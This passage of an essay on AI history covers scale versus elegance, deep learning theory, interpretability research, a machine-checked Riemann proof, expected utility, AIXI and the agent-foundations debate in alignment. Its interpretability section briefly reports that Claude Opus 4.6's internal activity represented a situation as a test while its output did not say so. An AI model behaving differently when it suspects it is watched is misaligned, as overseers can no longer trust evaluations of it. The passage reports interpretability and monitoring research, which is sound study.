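The result has limits. Brilliantov and colleagues designed Malena, so they may have tuned it more carefully than the other harnesses, although they fixed faults in the others. Some of their confidence intervals are wide enough to hide a modest benefit. The models may have seen discussions of the Kaggle competitions during training, but Malena also did about as well as the other harnesses on newer scientific research tasks. Kaggle tasks also let an agent score its own attempts on practice data within hours, so a harness might matter more on tasks where an agent can't tell how well it is doing.

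Brooks could fairly point out that much of the human work went into training models to use tools, and that people still wrote Malena's instructions and chose its tools. Malena also wasn't the cheapest option, because it resends its whole history at every step. A run with GLM 5.2 cost about $12 in model use, compared with about $2 for one of its rivals, on top of at least $24 for the hardware.

The one exception was Gemma 4 31B, a smaller and weaker model. It scored somewhat better on average with an elaborate harness than with Malena, though the difference in medals may have been chance. A team that can only run a small model may therefore still benefit from building a harness, but should expect to discard much of it once it can afford a better model.

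## Which kinds of elegance does the record count against?

If "elegant" means having a simple method, the winners in this history were more elegant than many of the losers. The procedure that trained AlphaGo Zero takes about a paragraph to describe, while much of the machinery in Cyc and Hearsay-II was ad hoc. This makes "scale beat elegance" a poor summary of the history, though many people use it.

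Systems with tidy contents have a poor record. Nobody has built a broadly capable system by giving a general reasoning engine a few tidy axioms. Tidy contents did work where people knew the complete rules, as with tax software, or could narrow the problem until the rules were complete, as Chapman did for TWEAK.

The two kinds of simplicity can occur separately:

| | Simple contents | Complex contents |
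|---|---|---|
| Simple method | A single threshold unit: one learning rule and a few weights | Chinchilla: one main learning rule and 70 billion learned values |
| Complex method | TWEAK: one condition, which Chapman found by studying a decade of other people's planners | Cyc: about 30 million assertions, which people wrote over four decades |

Only systems in the top right corner have kept improving over a wide range of tasks. The two systems with simple contents work only on narrow problems.

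The most informative comparison is between Cyc and a language model such as Chinchilla. Both hold a huge, untidy collection of everyday knowledge, so the main difference is how they acquired it, and the language model's simple method did far better. But both complex methods in the table relied on people to do the work by hand, so the comparison can't show whether Cyc's method failed because it was complicated or because it depended on human labour.

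### How simple is the winning method?

The central rule for training a neural network fits on one line:

new value = old value − step size × slope

The slope is how fast the error rises as the value increases. If a value is 3, the slope is 2 and the step size is 0.1, the new value is 2.8. The computer does this for every value in the network, then repeats with more examples.

The rule doesn't specify the step size, how to change it during training, which starting values to pick, or how to stop the numbers inside the network from growing or shrinking out of control. Engineers have to work these out, and they mostly learned how by trial and error.

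In December 2017, Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht won an award at NIPS, a leading machine learning conference, for a paper written ten years earlier. Rahimi complained in his acceptance speech that "machine learning has become alchemy" (Synced, 2017). Alchemists also made real discoveries, but they could not explain why their recipes worked.

One of Rahimi's examples was batch normalisation, a popular trick that rescales the numbers passing through a network during training. Its inventors said it worked by reducing "internal covariate shift", the change in each layer's inputs as earlier layers learn. Rahimi complained that nobody really knew what this was or whether reducing it helped. In 2018 researchers at MIT tested the explanation by adding random noise after the rescaling, which brought the shift back. The networks still trained well, so the textbook explanation for why batch normalisation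 works is apparently wrong.

Rahimi thought this mattered because of how people were starting to use machine learning. Live Science's *Google AI Expert* quotes him as writing that alchemy is fine for "building photo-sharing services", but he worried about systems for healthcare and public debate. He and several colleagues later proposed remedies, such as removing the parts of a new method one at a time to see which ones it needs.

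Yann LeCun, who then led AI research at Facebook, called the charge insulting and wrong. In *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, he argued that inventions almost always come before the theory that explains them, as the telescope came before optics and the steam engine before thermodynamics. He thought this was because theorists like to study simple phenomena and take on a complicated one only once it has practical importance.

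LeCun also thought Rahimi's attitude was dangerous. Neural networks often worked well, but there was no guarantee that training would find a good solution, so most researchers abandoned them for over ten years in favor of methods with better proofs. He compared this to looking for your car keys under a street light when you know you dropped them somewhere else.

LeCun was right about that episode, as the switch to support vector machines and the later success of AlexNet show. But his history of technology is selective. He correctly lists radio as coming before information theory, but radio itself came out of theory. Heinrich Hertz first produced radio waves more than twenty years after Maxwell's equations implied that they should exist.

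Cryptography is another case where theory led to new inventions. Windows on Theory's *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* (2018) compares the alchemy in machine learning with cryptography before Shannon, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman. For centuries, people invented ciphers by ingenuity and others broke them. In 1976 Diffie and Hellman used number theory to show how two strangers could agree on a secret key while an eavesdropper listened to everything they sent. It seems unlikely that anyone would have found this method by tinkering with ciphers.

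### What theory has explained since

Deep learning theory has made progress since 2017, and some of it is useful. The best step size for a small network is often wrong for a large one, because a unit in a wider network adds up more inputs. If every weight moves by the same amount, the total changes more. In 2022 Greg Yang and colleagues at Microsoft and OpenAI worked out how to scale the step size and starting weights to cancel this effect. They tuned a network with 40 million parameters and used the same settings for one with 6.7 billion. The large network did better than the published version of the same size, and the tuning took only 7% as much compute as training it once.

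Another line of work explained why training succeeds when the standard theory implies it shouldn't. Suppose the error is shaped like a bowl. Each step then multiplies a value's distance from the bottom by 1 − step size × curvature. With a step size of 0.1 and a curvature of 15, this factor is −0.5, so the value overshoots the bottom but ends up closer to it. With a curvature of 25, the factor is −1.5, so each step moves the value further away. At this step size, the curvature therefore has to stay below 20 for the value to approach the bottom.

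In 2021 Jeremy Cohen and colleagues found that the curvature in real networks rises to this limit, about 20, and then hovers there while the error falls unevenly. In 2025 Cohen's group published equations that closely follow the average path of a network training in this way.

Also in 2025, Andrew Gordon Wilson of New York University argued that older theory can explain why enormous networks don't just memorise their examples. He says they can represent very complicated solutions but are mildly biased towards simple ones, unless those fit the data poorly. If so, a useful inductive bias can be a general bias towards simplicity, without a tidy model of space or objects built in.

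None of this lets anyone work out a finished model's abilities from its training recipe. Researchers found the scaling laws by measurement and fitted the constants afterwards. In October 2026, Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* compared neural networks to steam engines before thermodynamics, a comparison LeCun had made almost nine years earlier.

So the winning method has a simple core and a lot of craft around it, which gave Russell and Norvig reason to suggest that deep learning might be a resurgence of the scruffies. But the craft is about training networks in general and contains very little about chess, grammar or cats. Sutton's argument therefore allows this kind of scruffiness, which is different from Cyc's.

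### Can people read what a network has learned?

Complex contents could still be readable, as a telephone directory is. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to reverse-engineer trained networks by finding out what their parts do.

Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* covers interpretability research up to 2025. Researchers first looked for one neuron (a unit of the network) per concept, but did not find such a neat match. In 2023 they had more success with combinations of neurons. Neurons 1 and 2 firing together might mean "cat", while 1 and 3 might mean "chair". A network could then represent far more concepts than it has neurons, since even 100 neurons form 4,950 pairs. But the method worked much less well on real language models than on tiny ones. A combination that seemed to mean "God" might also respond to any vaguely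 awe-inspiring text, and different teams mapped the same model differently.

Two leading teams have since adopted less ambitious goals. Google DeepMind's team gave up trying to reverse-engineer whole networks in favour of work it could test on practical safety problems. Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, pointed to a case at Anthropic where a simple way of steering a model's internal activity had worked better than complex methods. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, described a similar change at Anthropic. Its team had mainly been trying to understand networks fully, by breaking them into parts and describing how the parts interact. It now concentrates on work that should help with safety within 18 months. A complete account of a model's mechanisms had proved difficult to produce. Tools that translate internal activity into text were already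 useful for monitoring, though not reliable enough to be the main defence.

One such tool uses two copies of a language model. The first turns a snapshot of the network's internal activity, a long list of numbers, into a description in English. The second rebuilds the numbers from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for rebuilding the numbers closely, so the description has to carry information about them. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) used this tool to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. They found cases where the model's internal activity represented the situation as a test but its output did not mention this. The training does not directly reward true descriptions, so they checked their findings with other methods.

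In October 2026 Nick Cammarata of the start-up Goodfire argued that networks are "already clean" and that earlier researchers had misread them. His example was a neuron in a vision network that seemed to respond to an arbitrary mixture of animal faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata found that it responds to pointed shapes, including pool tables and cats' faces, but not to a dobermann's face. In 2023 he managed to interpret only 1.7% of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an early language model. He now estimates from a random sample of 500 that about 70% have one main meaning, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*.

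The two percentages come from different kinds of measurement, as thezvi points out in *I Can See Everything*, so they don't show a forty-fold improvement. But other work points the same way. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that describing a model's computation takes about the same number of single neurons as of the neuron combinations researchers had been using. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) reports that Goodfire removed the weakest 92% of neuron activations in a type of model that uses only some of its parts at a time, and the loss rose by only 2.9%.

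Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, doubts that this changes much. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* reports his complaint that Cammarata's definition of a single-meaning neuron is too loose. He also worries that knowing a neuron's main function does not rule out other functions. A neuron for pointed shapes might do something different when it fires with a neuron for socks.

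Even if Cammarata is right, the model's contents would not be simple. Seventy percent of 307,200 neurons is about 215,000 separate meanings, in a model that is tiny by 2026 standards, and the connections between them would still need explaining. People could read the contents, which would greatly help anyone who wants to inspect a model, but nobody could have written them down in advance.

### Simple descriptions of messy systems

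Physics has many simple descriptions of messy systems. The pressure of a gas depends on its temperature, its volume and the amount of gas, and an engineer can use this law without tracking individual molecules. Hoffmann's formula similarly uses only two quantities to predict the loss of a language model with 70 billion learned values.

The difficulty of fully explaining a network's mechanisms is therefore weak evidence against simple descriptions of its behaviour. Sutton conflates mechanisms with behaviour when he rejects simple ways of thinking about minds, yet in the same paragraph he writes that a good method must find "good approximations" to a complex world. Theorists may be able to find good approximations to minds too.

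But simple descriptions can be too coarse for what people want to know. Hoffmann's formula predicts a model's average loss but not whether the model will lie. Lindsey's team now also looks for ways to describe models at different levels of abstraction, but it isn't yet clear how simple the useful descriptions are.

### Building and understanding

Sutton's cases are about which systems performed best. Chomsky has long complained that this is the wrong test for a science. At a symposium for MIT's 150th anniversary in 2011, he criticised researchers who use statistics to imitate behaviour without trying to understand it. In an interview the following year, he said that science since Galileo has looked for fundamental principles first and added complicating factors later. He thought that fitting unanalysed data might produce something useful but led away from understanding.

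Norvig, who was then director of research at Google, replied in a 2011 essay. He agreed that engineering success is not the goal of science, but thought it was evidence that a model has got something right. He also argued that language may not have the kind of simple laws Chomsky wanted. The spelling rule "i before e except after c" is short and memorable, but a table of frequencies, though uglier, is more accurate. In a huge sample of English text, "cie" is more common than "cei" because of words such as "science" and "ancient".

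His best example concerned one of Chomsky's own arguments. In 1957 Chomsky had written that "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" is grammatical and the same words in reverse order are not, although neither had ever occurred in English. He concluded that any statistical model would rule out both as equally remote from English. In 2000 the computer scientist Fernando Pereira tested this with a simple model that grouped words by which words tend to appear next to them. The model gave the grammatical sentence a probability about 200,000 times higher than the reversed one.

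This is a good answer to the claim that statistics can't capture grammar, but it only partly answers the complaint about understanding. Pereira's model was simple enough for a person to see why it worked. That is much harder with today's language models, although they are far better at grammar.

People often confuse this claim with Chomsky's separate claim that the basic features of language do not come from experience. According to Language Log's *Chomsky and the origins of AI research* (2026), LeCun decided as a student that Chomsky had to be wrong because "we learn everything". Language models are relevant to that dispute because they show how much grammar a machine can learn from text, but they don't settle whether building a machine that speaks well is the same as explaining speech.

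Mathematicians now face the same question. *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026) presents a declaration by 25 winners of the Fields Medal, among the highest honours in mathematics. They accept that AI can solve major open problems, but write that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. In the past, whoever solved a famous problem almost certainly had a new idea, which other mathematicians then simplified and taught until it reached the textbooks. The medallists fear that a stream of quick solutions will bring the answers without this process.

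Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, predicted in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026) that the medallists' objections would "not age well". He agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but points out that standards for it have changed before. The proof that classifies the finite simple groups took decades and thousands of pages, more than any individual can fully absorb. Nguyen is right that mathematicians can cope with proofs like that, but the medallists worry about whether anyone will do the work of digesting the new ones, and precedents from when mathematics moved more slowly don't show that anyone will.

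### A messy searcher and a tidy checker

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which came two months later, shows that people can build something without understanding how it works. Claude and Alpöge found the proof in about six weeks, using a network whose workings nobody can fully explain. They wrote it in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check.

Lean's checker is as neat as anything McCarthy wanted. It accepts a step only if a fixed set of logical rules allows it. Given "if A then B", it will accept "B" from "A" but not "A" from "B", however plausible the surrounding argument sounds. The check doesn't depend on how the prover found the step, so the prover can use any method, however scruffy.

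Checking a proof is also much easier than finding one. HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026) reports that two independent checkers accepted the 17-million-line proof, one in about 28 minutes and the other in about 3. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the faster checker, con-leche, comes with a formal proof that it can't accept an incorrect proof.

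People still had to check that the computer had proved the right statement. A correct proof of a subtly weaker statement would be worthless, and so would one that assumed the answer. Mathematicians therefore confirmed that the statement matched the existing definition in Lean's main library and that the proof relied on only three standard axioms.

In this division of labour, a learned system does the reasoning and formal logic is used to catch its mistakes, whereas the neats of the 1970s wanted to use logic for the reasoning itself. This requires an exact statement to check, which is available in mathematics and some software but not in most of life. No program can decide by fixed rules whether a translation is graceful or a business plan is wise.

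The checker guarantees that the proof is correct but doesn't help people understand it. The Fields medallist James Maynard was "super excited" by the result but noted that no human yet fully understands the proof, according to IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Within days Anthropic had used Claude to cut the proof by 99.6%, to 76,000 lines, as thezvi reports in *AI #196*, so most of the original length came from the search, not the mathematics. This is what Bundy meant by teasing neat techniques out of scruffy programs, though here a machine did it. The shorter proof may not be enlightening, but a group of people could read 76,000 lines.

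### A worked example

How much should all this change someone's mind about elegance? A calculation with invented numbers shows why the answer depends on the kind.

Take someone who starts out 50% confident that the contents of capable minds are simple enough for people to write down. If that were true, a history in which learned, messy systems kept overtaking hand-built ones would be surprising. Give it a probability of 10%. If it were false, the same history would be likely, say 80%. By Bayes' theorem, the new confidence is:

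(0.5 × 0.1) ÷ (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.05 ÷ 0.45 = 11%

The same person is also 50% confident that some simple theory predicts how capable minds behave. The history of hand-built systems affects this confidence only through what it implies about contents. Suppose the person thinks such a theory has a 55% chance of existing if contents are simple and a 45% chance if they are complex. Their confidence then falls to 0.11 × 55% + 0.89 × 45%, or about 46%. Someone who thinks simple contents and a simple theory are closely linked, with chances of 90% and 10%, ends up at about 19%.

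| Belief | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Contents are simple | 50% | 11% |
| A simple description exists (weak link to contents) | 50% | 46% |
| A simple description exists (strong link to contents) | 50% | 19% |

The calculation treats the whole history as one piece of evidence that favours complex contents by eight to one. Multiplying by eight for each case would be a mistake, because ten cases would give odds of about a billion to one even though they share many of the same methods and hardware.

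People who accept the same history can therefore disagree about whether AI systems have simple descriptions, because they disagree about how strongly messy insides count against one. Messy insides don't seem to rule out simple laws, since gases and language models have both. But those laws describe averages. A theory of what an agent will choose, such as an ideal-agent theory of perfectly rational choice, has to get individual decisions right, and a formula for average loss is little evidence that any simple theory can.

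## What do elegant theories of agents say, and how do they relate to the bitter lesson?

The best-known ideal-agent theory is expected utility theory, which Abelson thought was bad psychology. The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern gave it its modern form in the 1940s. They worked out what follows if an agent's preferences between gambles obey four rules, or axioms:

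- *Completeness*: given any two options, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- *Transitivity*: an agent that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
- *Continuity*: if the agent prefers A to B and B to C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- *Independence*: if the agent prefers A to B, it also prefers a 10% chance of A to a 10% chance of B, as long as the other 90% is the same in both gambles. The same goes for any other percentage.

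They proved that an agent obeys all four axioms exactly when we can give each outcome a number, its utility, such that the agent always prefers the gamble with the higher average utility.

Suppose someone would rather have a bicycle than a kettle, and a kettle than nothing. Give the bicycle a utility of 1 and nothing a utility of 0. By continuity, some chance of the bicycle is exactly as good as a certain kettle. If that chance is 30%, the kettle's utility is 0.3. Now offer the person a choice between a 50% chance of the kettle and a 10% chance of the bicycle. Independence allows replacing the kettle with its equivalent, a 30% chance of the bicycle, so the first gamble is as good as a 15% chance of the bicycle. The person should therefore take the first gamble, which also has the higher average utility, 0.15 against 0.10.

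This is only a simple description of the agent. The agent's choices have to fit the description, but it doesn't have to store utilities or do any arithmetic. The theorem also doesn't specify what the agent wants.

### Money pumps

The usual argument for obeying the axioms is that someone can take money from an agent that breaks them, using only trades that the agent accepts. Take an agent that prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries and cherries to apples, and will pay £1 for any swap it likes. It starts with an apple and pays £1 to swap it for cherries, £1 to swap the cherries for a banana, and £1 to swap the banana for an apple. It now has what it started with and is £3 poorer.

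A similar trick works against people who violate independence. Someone who shared the majority's preferences in Kahneman and Tversky's experiment would take 3,000 pounds for certain over an 80% chance of 4,000, but would take a 20% chance of 4,000 over a 25% chance of 3,000. Suppose this person has a ticket that pays 3,000 if a draw succeeds, which happens 25% of the time. Before the draw, they will pay a pound to swap it for a ticket that gives an 80% chance of 4,000 if the draw succeeds, because that amounts to a 20% chance overall. If the draw succeeds, they will pay another pound to swap their 80% chance of 4,000 for a certain 3,000. They end up with 2,998 if the draw succeeds and lose a pound if it fails, so they would have done better either way by keeping the original ticket.

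But a person who sees the second swap coming can refuse the first, or accept it and then refuse to swap again. The pump also works only if somebody knows the agent's preferences and keeps offering trades. And it works badly against an agent that violates completeness, such as one that can't rank two very different jobs. Such an agent can avoid losses by never accepting something worse than an option it has already given up. Money pumps show that some inconsistencies lead to losses in some situations, but not that every capable agent must obey all four axioms.

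### AIXI

Von Neumann and Morgenstern took the probabilities as given. In 2000 the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed AIXI, an ideal agent that works them out for itself. At each step it takes an action and receives an observation and a reward, and it tries to collect as much reward as possible. Veness, Ng and colleagues (2009), in *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation*, give a one-line formula for its choice, which is easier to read in two parts:

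weight = Σ 2<sup>−ℓ(q)</sup>, over all programs q for which U(q, a<sub>1</sub>…a<sub>t+m</sub>) = o<sub>1</sub>r<sub>1</sub>…o<sub>t+m</sub>r<sub>t+m</sub>

a<sub>t</sub> = arg max Σ … max Σ (r<sub>t</sub> + … + r<sub>t+m</sub>) × weight

The symbols mean:

- t is the present step, and m is how many further steps the agent looks ahead.
- a, o and r are the action, observation and reward at a given step.
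- U is a universal Turing machine, a simple computer that can run any program. q is a program for it, and ℓ(q) is the program's length in bits.
- Each Σ in the second line adds up everything the agent might observe and receive at one step. Each max picks the best action at a later step, and arg max picks the action to take now.

Each program is a hypothesis about how the world works. The first line keeps only the programs that, given the agent's actions, print exactly the observations and rewards in question, so it excludes any program that gets the past wrong.

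Shorter programs get more weight. A 10-bit program has a weight of 2<sup>−10</sup>, or 1/1,024, which is eight times the weight of a 13-bit program, 2<sup>−13</sup>, or 1/8,192. A program's weight is the chance of producing it by flipping a coin for each bit.

Suppose only these two programs fit everything AIXI has seen, and it can press a left or a right button. The left button gives a reward of 1 under both programs, while the right button gives 0 under the 10-bit program and 5 under the 13-bit one. If AIXI has one press left, the right button's expected reward is 5 × 1/9, or about 0.56, so it presses left. With ten presses left, always pressing left gives a total of 10. Trying the right button once reveals which program is correct. Eight times out of nine, AIXI gets nothing from that press and then 9 from the left button, and one time in nine it gets 50 by pressing right every time. That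 averages about 13.6, so it tries the right button. AIXI explores in this way without any separate rule for curiosity, as Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) point out in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report that Hutter co-wrote.

AIXI also learns quickly, in one sense. If the shortest program for the true environment has K bits, the expected squared errors in AIXI's predictions add up to at most 0.69 × K, however long it runs. If that program has 13 bits, the limit is about 9.

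*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) generalizes AIXI by replacing its sum of rewards with a utility for each possible history. A best policy still exists if the utility function is continuous, which roughly means that events matter less and less the further they are in the future.

### The bitter lesson without a budget

AIXI consists entirely of search and learning, the two methods Sutton recommended relying on. It searches through possible futures and learns by dropping programs that made wrong predictions. It starts with no knowledge of space, objects, chess or other people. Its method can be written in two lines, but it contains an endless collection of programs, which fits Sutton's view that the contents of a mind are endlessly complex. AIXI can therefore be read as the bitter lesson taken to its extreme, with unlimited compute and no need for built-in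 knowledge.

But Sutton's lesson is about compute that grows and is always finite, so it matters a great deal how well a method uses it. In discussing the bitter lesson, Genewein and colleagues argue that simply giving brute-force search more compute fails in almost every realistic domain, including chess. In their view, breakthroughs come from making search more efficient, for example by learning to estimate how good a position is without playing it out. AIXI is defined with unlimited compute, so it never has to make search more efficient or decide how long to work on a problem.

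AIXI is also uncomputable, meaning that no computer program can implement it. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, gives a short proof for the prediction half, based on an argument by the philosopher Hilary Putnam. For any program that predicts the next bit of a sequence, we can build a sequence by running the program and always choosing a next bit to which it gave a probability of no more than 50%. A computer can generate this sequence, but the program will never learn to predict it. AIXI's predictor can learn every computable sequence only because it isn't computable itself. Programs can approximate it by running more and more candidate programs for longer, but they can't calculate how large the remaining error is.

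### What counts as short?

A program's length depends on the language it is written in. For pure prediction this hardly matters, because any universal machine can imitate any other with a translation program of fixed length, so changing machines adds only a limited number of errors. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed that AIXI has no such guarantee.

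One of their examples is a "dogmatic" machine, which can be built around any computable way of behaving, such as doing nothing. The machine has a very short program for a world that looks normal as long as the agent behaves that way, but gives it zero reward forever once it does anything else. With one choice of settings, AIXI considers this world about 91% likely. If rewards range from 0 to 1, disobeying is worth at most 0.09 on average, so AIXI obeys as long as it expects more than 0.1 from obeying. Because it never disobeys, it never finds out that it wouldn't be punished, and its 91% estimate never changes.

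On this machine, ordinary programs need to be only about four bits longer than usual. That would make little difference to a predictor, but it can determine how an agent behaves for its whole lifetime. Leike and Hutter also examined a proposed measure of intelligence that averages an agent's reward over all computable worlds, giving simpler worlds more weight. AIXI gets the highest possible score if the measure uses the same machine as AIXI. If the measure uses a different machine, AIXI can score close to the lowest possible, and an agent that does nothing can score close to the highest. They concluded that AIXI is a "relative theory" of intelligence. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) reports that people had conjectured that AIXI would eventually act optimally in every computable world, and that this is false for the same reason.

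The dogmatic machine is contrived, but nobody has found a principled way to pick a natural one. Forcing the agent to explore more would help, though Leike and Hutter warn that one such agent has to try actions it knows are probably disastrous. The choice of machine is an inductive bias, so someone has to build one in even with unlimited compute.

### An agent outside its world

Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare AIXI to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but isn't inside the game. AIXI assumes that nothing in the world can change how it makes decisions. A real robot has to avoid dropping a hammer on its own processor, but AIXI can't represent the effect this would have on its thinking. Nor can any of the worlds it considers contain another AIXI, because those worlds are all computable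 and AIXI isn't.

An obvious fix is to let the agent predict its own actions by the same rules as everything else. Wyeth and Hutter proved that if an adversary picks the actions, such an agent may never reliably learn the pattern, even in a trivial world that just repeats each action back to it. They don't know whether it would also fail if it chose its own actions.

A more successful approach gives the agent and the worlds it considers access to the same imaginary device, a "reflective oracle", which answers questions about what programs with access to it would do. This lets such agents model one another. Wyeth and Hutter think highly of this approach, but the agent still has unlimited time to compute, which they call a serious limitation.

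### What the approximations achieved

Veness and colleagues, including David Silver, who later led the AlphaGo work, built the first practical approximation of AIXI. They replaced the search through all futures with a method that mostly samples promising actions. A full search eight steps ahead in a small maze with four actions and 16 possible observations would mean checking about 280 trillion sequences. They also replaced the set of all programs with a much smaller set of models that predict the next bit from up to 96 of the most recent bits.

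They tested the agent on eight small problems, including noughts and crosses against a random opponent and a simplified form of poker. In another problem, there is a tiger behind one of two doors and gold behind the other. The reward is 10 for opening the door with the gold, −100 for opening the door with the tiger, and −1 for listening, which gives the correct answer 85% of the time. Opening a door after listening once gives an average reward of −6.5, but opening one after two matching answers gives about 6.7. The agent had to learn all this from experience.

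With enough practice and search, the agent came close to the best possible score on all eight problems. It needed over ten seconds of computation per move on the tiger problem and five million steps of practice on poker. The agent also learned to play a version of Pacman in which it could sense only its immediate surroundings. It found food and ran from ghosts but didn't learn to chase them after eating a power pill.

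This was impressive for 2009, because the same general design handled every problem. But for each problem the researchers chose how far back and ahead it looked, and they said it could not realistically cope with images or sound.

Later work has not led to anything much larger. *A Direct Approximation of AIXI Using Logical State Abstractions* (2022) made it easier to add background knowledge, which Sutton would advise against. In *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026), Kim and Lee designed an agent that predicts how much reward each action will bring without modelling the world. They proved that it eventually acts almost optimally if its hypotheses include a correct account of the rewards its own behaviour will bring. They tried a computable version on three of the small problems that Veness's group had used. Genewein and colleagues report that, in the same year, mainstream AI systems produced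 a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow.

### A design, a limit or a way to clear up concepts

People use ideal-agent theories for at least three purposes, and they need different evidence.

Someone who treats AIXI as a design expects to get a capable system by approximating the formula. That expectation would be wrong if such approximations kept losing to other systems with the same compute, and so far their record is poor. MuZero resembles AIXI because it searches with a learned model, but its success depended on neural networks, which aren't part of the formula. Genewein and colleagues, several of whom helped develop the theory, accept that it has not been the main driver of modern AI. The lesson for designers is that a method can be completely general and still improve too slowly with compute to be useful.

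Genewein and colleagues mainly treat AIXI as a limit that systems approach as they become more capable, however people build them. They suggest that training a language model to predict huge amounts of text can be seen as a rough approximation of AIXI's predictor. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) disputes this, arguing that more compute only fits the model better to the text that people selected and doesn't make training weigh all programs.

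Even a predictor that is close to the ideal on average can be far from it in particular worlds. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) proves that in some worlds the extra error can be about 2<sup>K</sup> times the average shortfall, where K is again the length of the world's shortest program. If the average shortfall is 0.001, the extra error could be around 1 in a 10-bit world and around 1,000 in a 20-bit one. Suwandi (2026), in *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction*, shows that acting on the predictions can increase this error. An agent looking for the best plan tends to choose plans that lead to situations its model is too optimistic about. If its plans lead to a situation 100 times as often as its training did, the error can be up to 100 times larger still.

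Expected utility theory is easier to test as a claim about the limit that agents approach as they become more capable. Researchers could offer the same trades to weaker and stronger AI systems and count how often each one falls for a money pump. If systems got much better at long, difficult tasks but broke the axioms just as often, this would count against the claim. The researchers would have to decide in advance what counts as an outcome. Otherwise a defender of the theory could always say that cherries after an apple are a different outcome from cherries after a banana, and then any behaviour maximises some utility function.

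A theory can also clarify concepts, even if nobody builds the agent it describes and no real system resembles it. Genewein and colleagues compare AIXI to thermodynamics, which doesn't tell an engineer how to build a modern engine. Negative results can clarify concepts too. Leike and Hutter showed that a natural-looking definition of intelligence depends on an arbitrary choice, and the difficulty of treating AIXI as part of the world it acts on made it clearer what a theory of a real agent would have to include.

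A theory can serve this purpose without producing capable systems, but not if its conclusions hold only because of unrealistic assumptions. In a small example that Wyeth and Hutter found, their agent fails in the world that repeats its actions, but the failure disappears if they rescale its probabilities to add up to one, which the original mathematics doesn't require. If most results about ideal agents depended on details like this, we would learn little from them about agents with limited time and memory.

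## Does the history of AI count against elegant theories of agents?

For decades, researchers tried to write down how a mind should reason, but learned systems that nobody had designed in detail kept outperforming what they built. A natural conclusion is that a few axioms about ideal agents won't tell us much about advanced AI either. AI alignment researchers, who work on getting AI systems to pursue what people intend, have debated this for about a decade.

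Much of the argument has been about the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit. Its researchers worked on agent foundations, the mathematical study of idealised agents in order to understand and align advanced AI. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, preferred to look for ways to align the messy systems that machine learning produces. Around the start of 2017, Jessica Taylor, then at MIRI, listed the intuitions behind each approach.

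MIRI's researchers thought that confusion about a subject often disappears once someone works out the algorithm behind it, even if the subject had looked messy. Taylor's example was minimax, the rule a chess program follows when it assumes that each player will choose their best move. People do something like this in their heads, and minimax states it exactly, so we can understand why a minimax program chose a move. MIRI hoped to find a comparable rule for intelligent reasoning in general, so that people could understand why an AI that approximated it acted as it did. Training a neural network can leave us as confused as before. For example, a network might learn to guess which mathematical conjectures are true without showing us how a reasoner should handle uncertainty about mathematics.

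Christiano disagreed partly because of AI's history. He thought good reasoning might be as hard to formalise as biology. AI researchers had often tried to write down an idealised version of how people do something, and this had not always produced the most capable systems. The success of deep learning suggested to him that the best way for a system to get good rules of reasoning was usually to learn them. He also argued, on practical grounds, that safety researchers are a small part of the field and so are unlikely to invent a better kind of AI than everyone else, and that a safe system that can't compete with unsafe ones may not help much.

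Taylor found all of these intuitions at least somewhat compelling, and they are largely compatible. The history of AI is evidence about which systems will be most capable. MIRI was mainly concerned with which systems people could understand well enough to trust, and it feared very capable systems that nobody understood.

### Momentum or fitness

In September 2018, Richard Ngo, another alignment researcher, named one side of the dispute "realism about rationality". According to *Something like realism about rationality*, a wiki page on the debate, people still disagree about what the dispute is.

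Ngo thought intelligence was more like evolutionary fitness than like momentum, partly because human minds and neural networks are both so messy. A realist about rationality expects intelligence to be like momentum, which is mass times velocity whether the object is a planet or a tennis ball. Biologists can't do without the concept of fitness, but they have no simple equation that gives an animal's fitness from its traits. Fitness depends on the whole animal and everything around it, so a thick coat that helps in the Arctic is a handicap in the desert.

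One reader defended the realists with an analogy to astronomy. Centuries ago, some people insisted that planets must move in circles because the circle is the simplest shape, while others said that nature was too complicated for any simple rule. The first group was wrong about circles, but later astronomers who also looked for simple rules found the answer. Ngo replied that planets happen to be easy to describe mathematically. Sociologists studying what makes people happy, or investors predicting which start-ups will succeed, may do better with experiments than with increasingly elegant equations.

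Abram Demski of MIRI accepted that rationality was closer to fitness than to momentum. But biologists have the theory of evolution even though nobody can calculate a squirrel's fitness, and he wanted a similar theory of agents.

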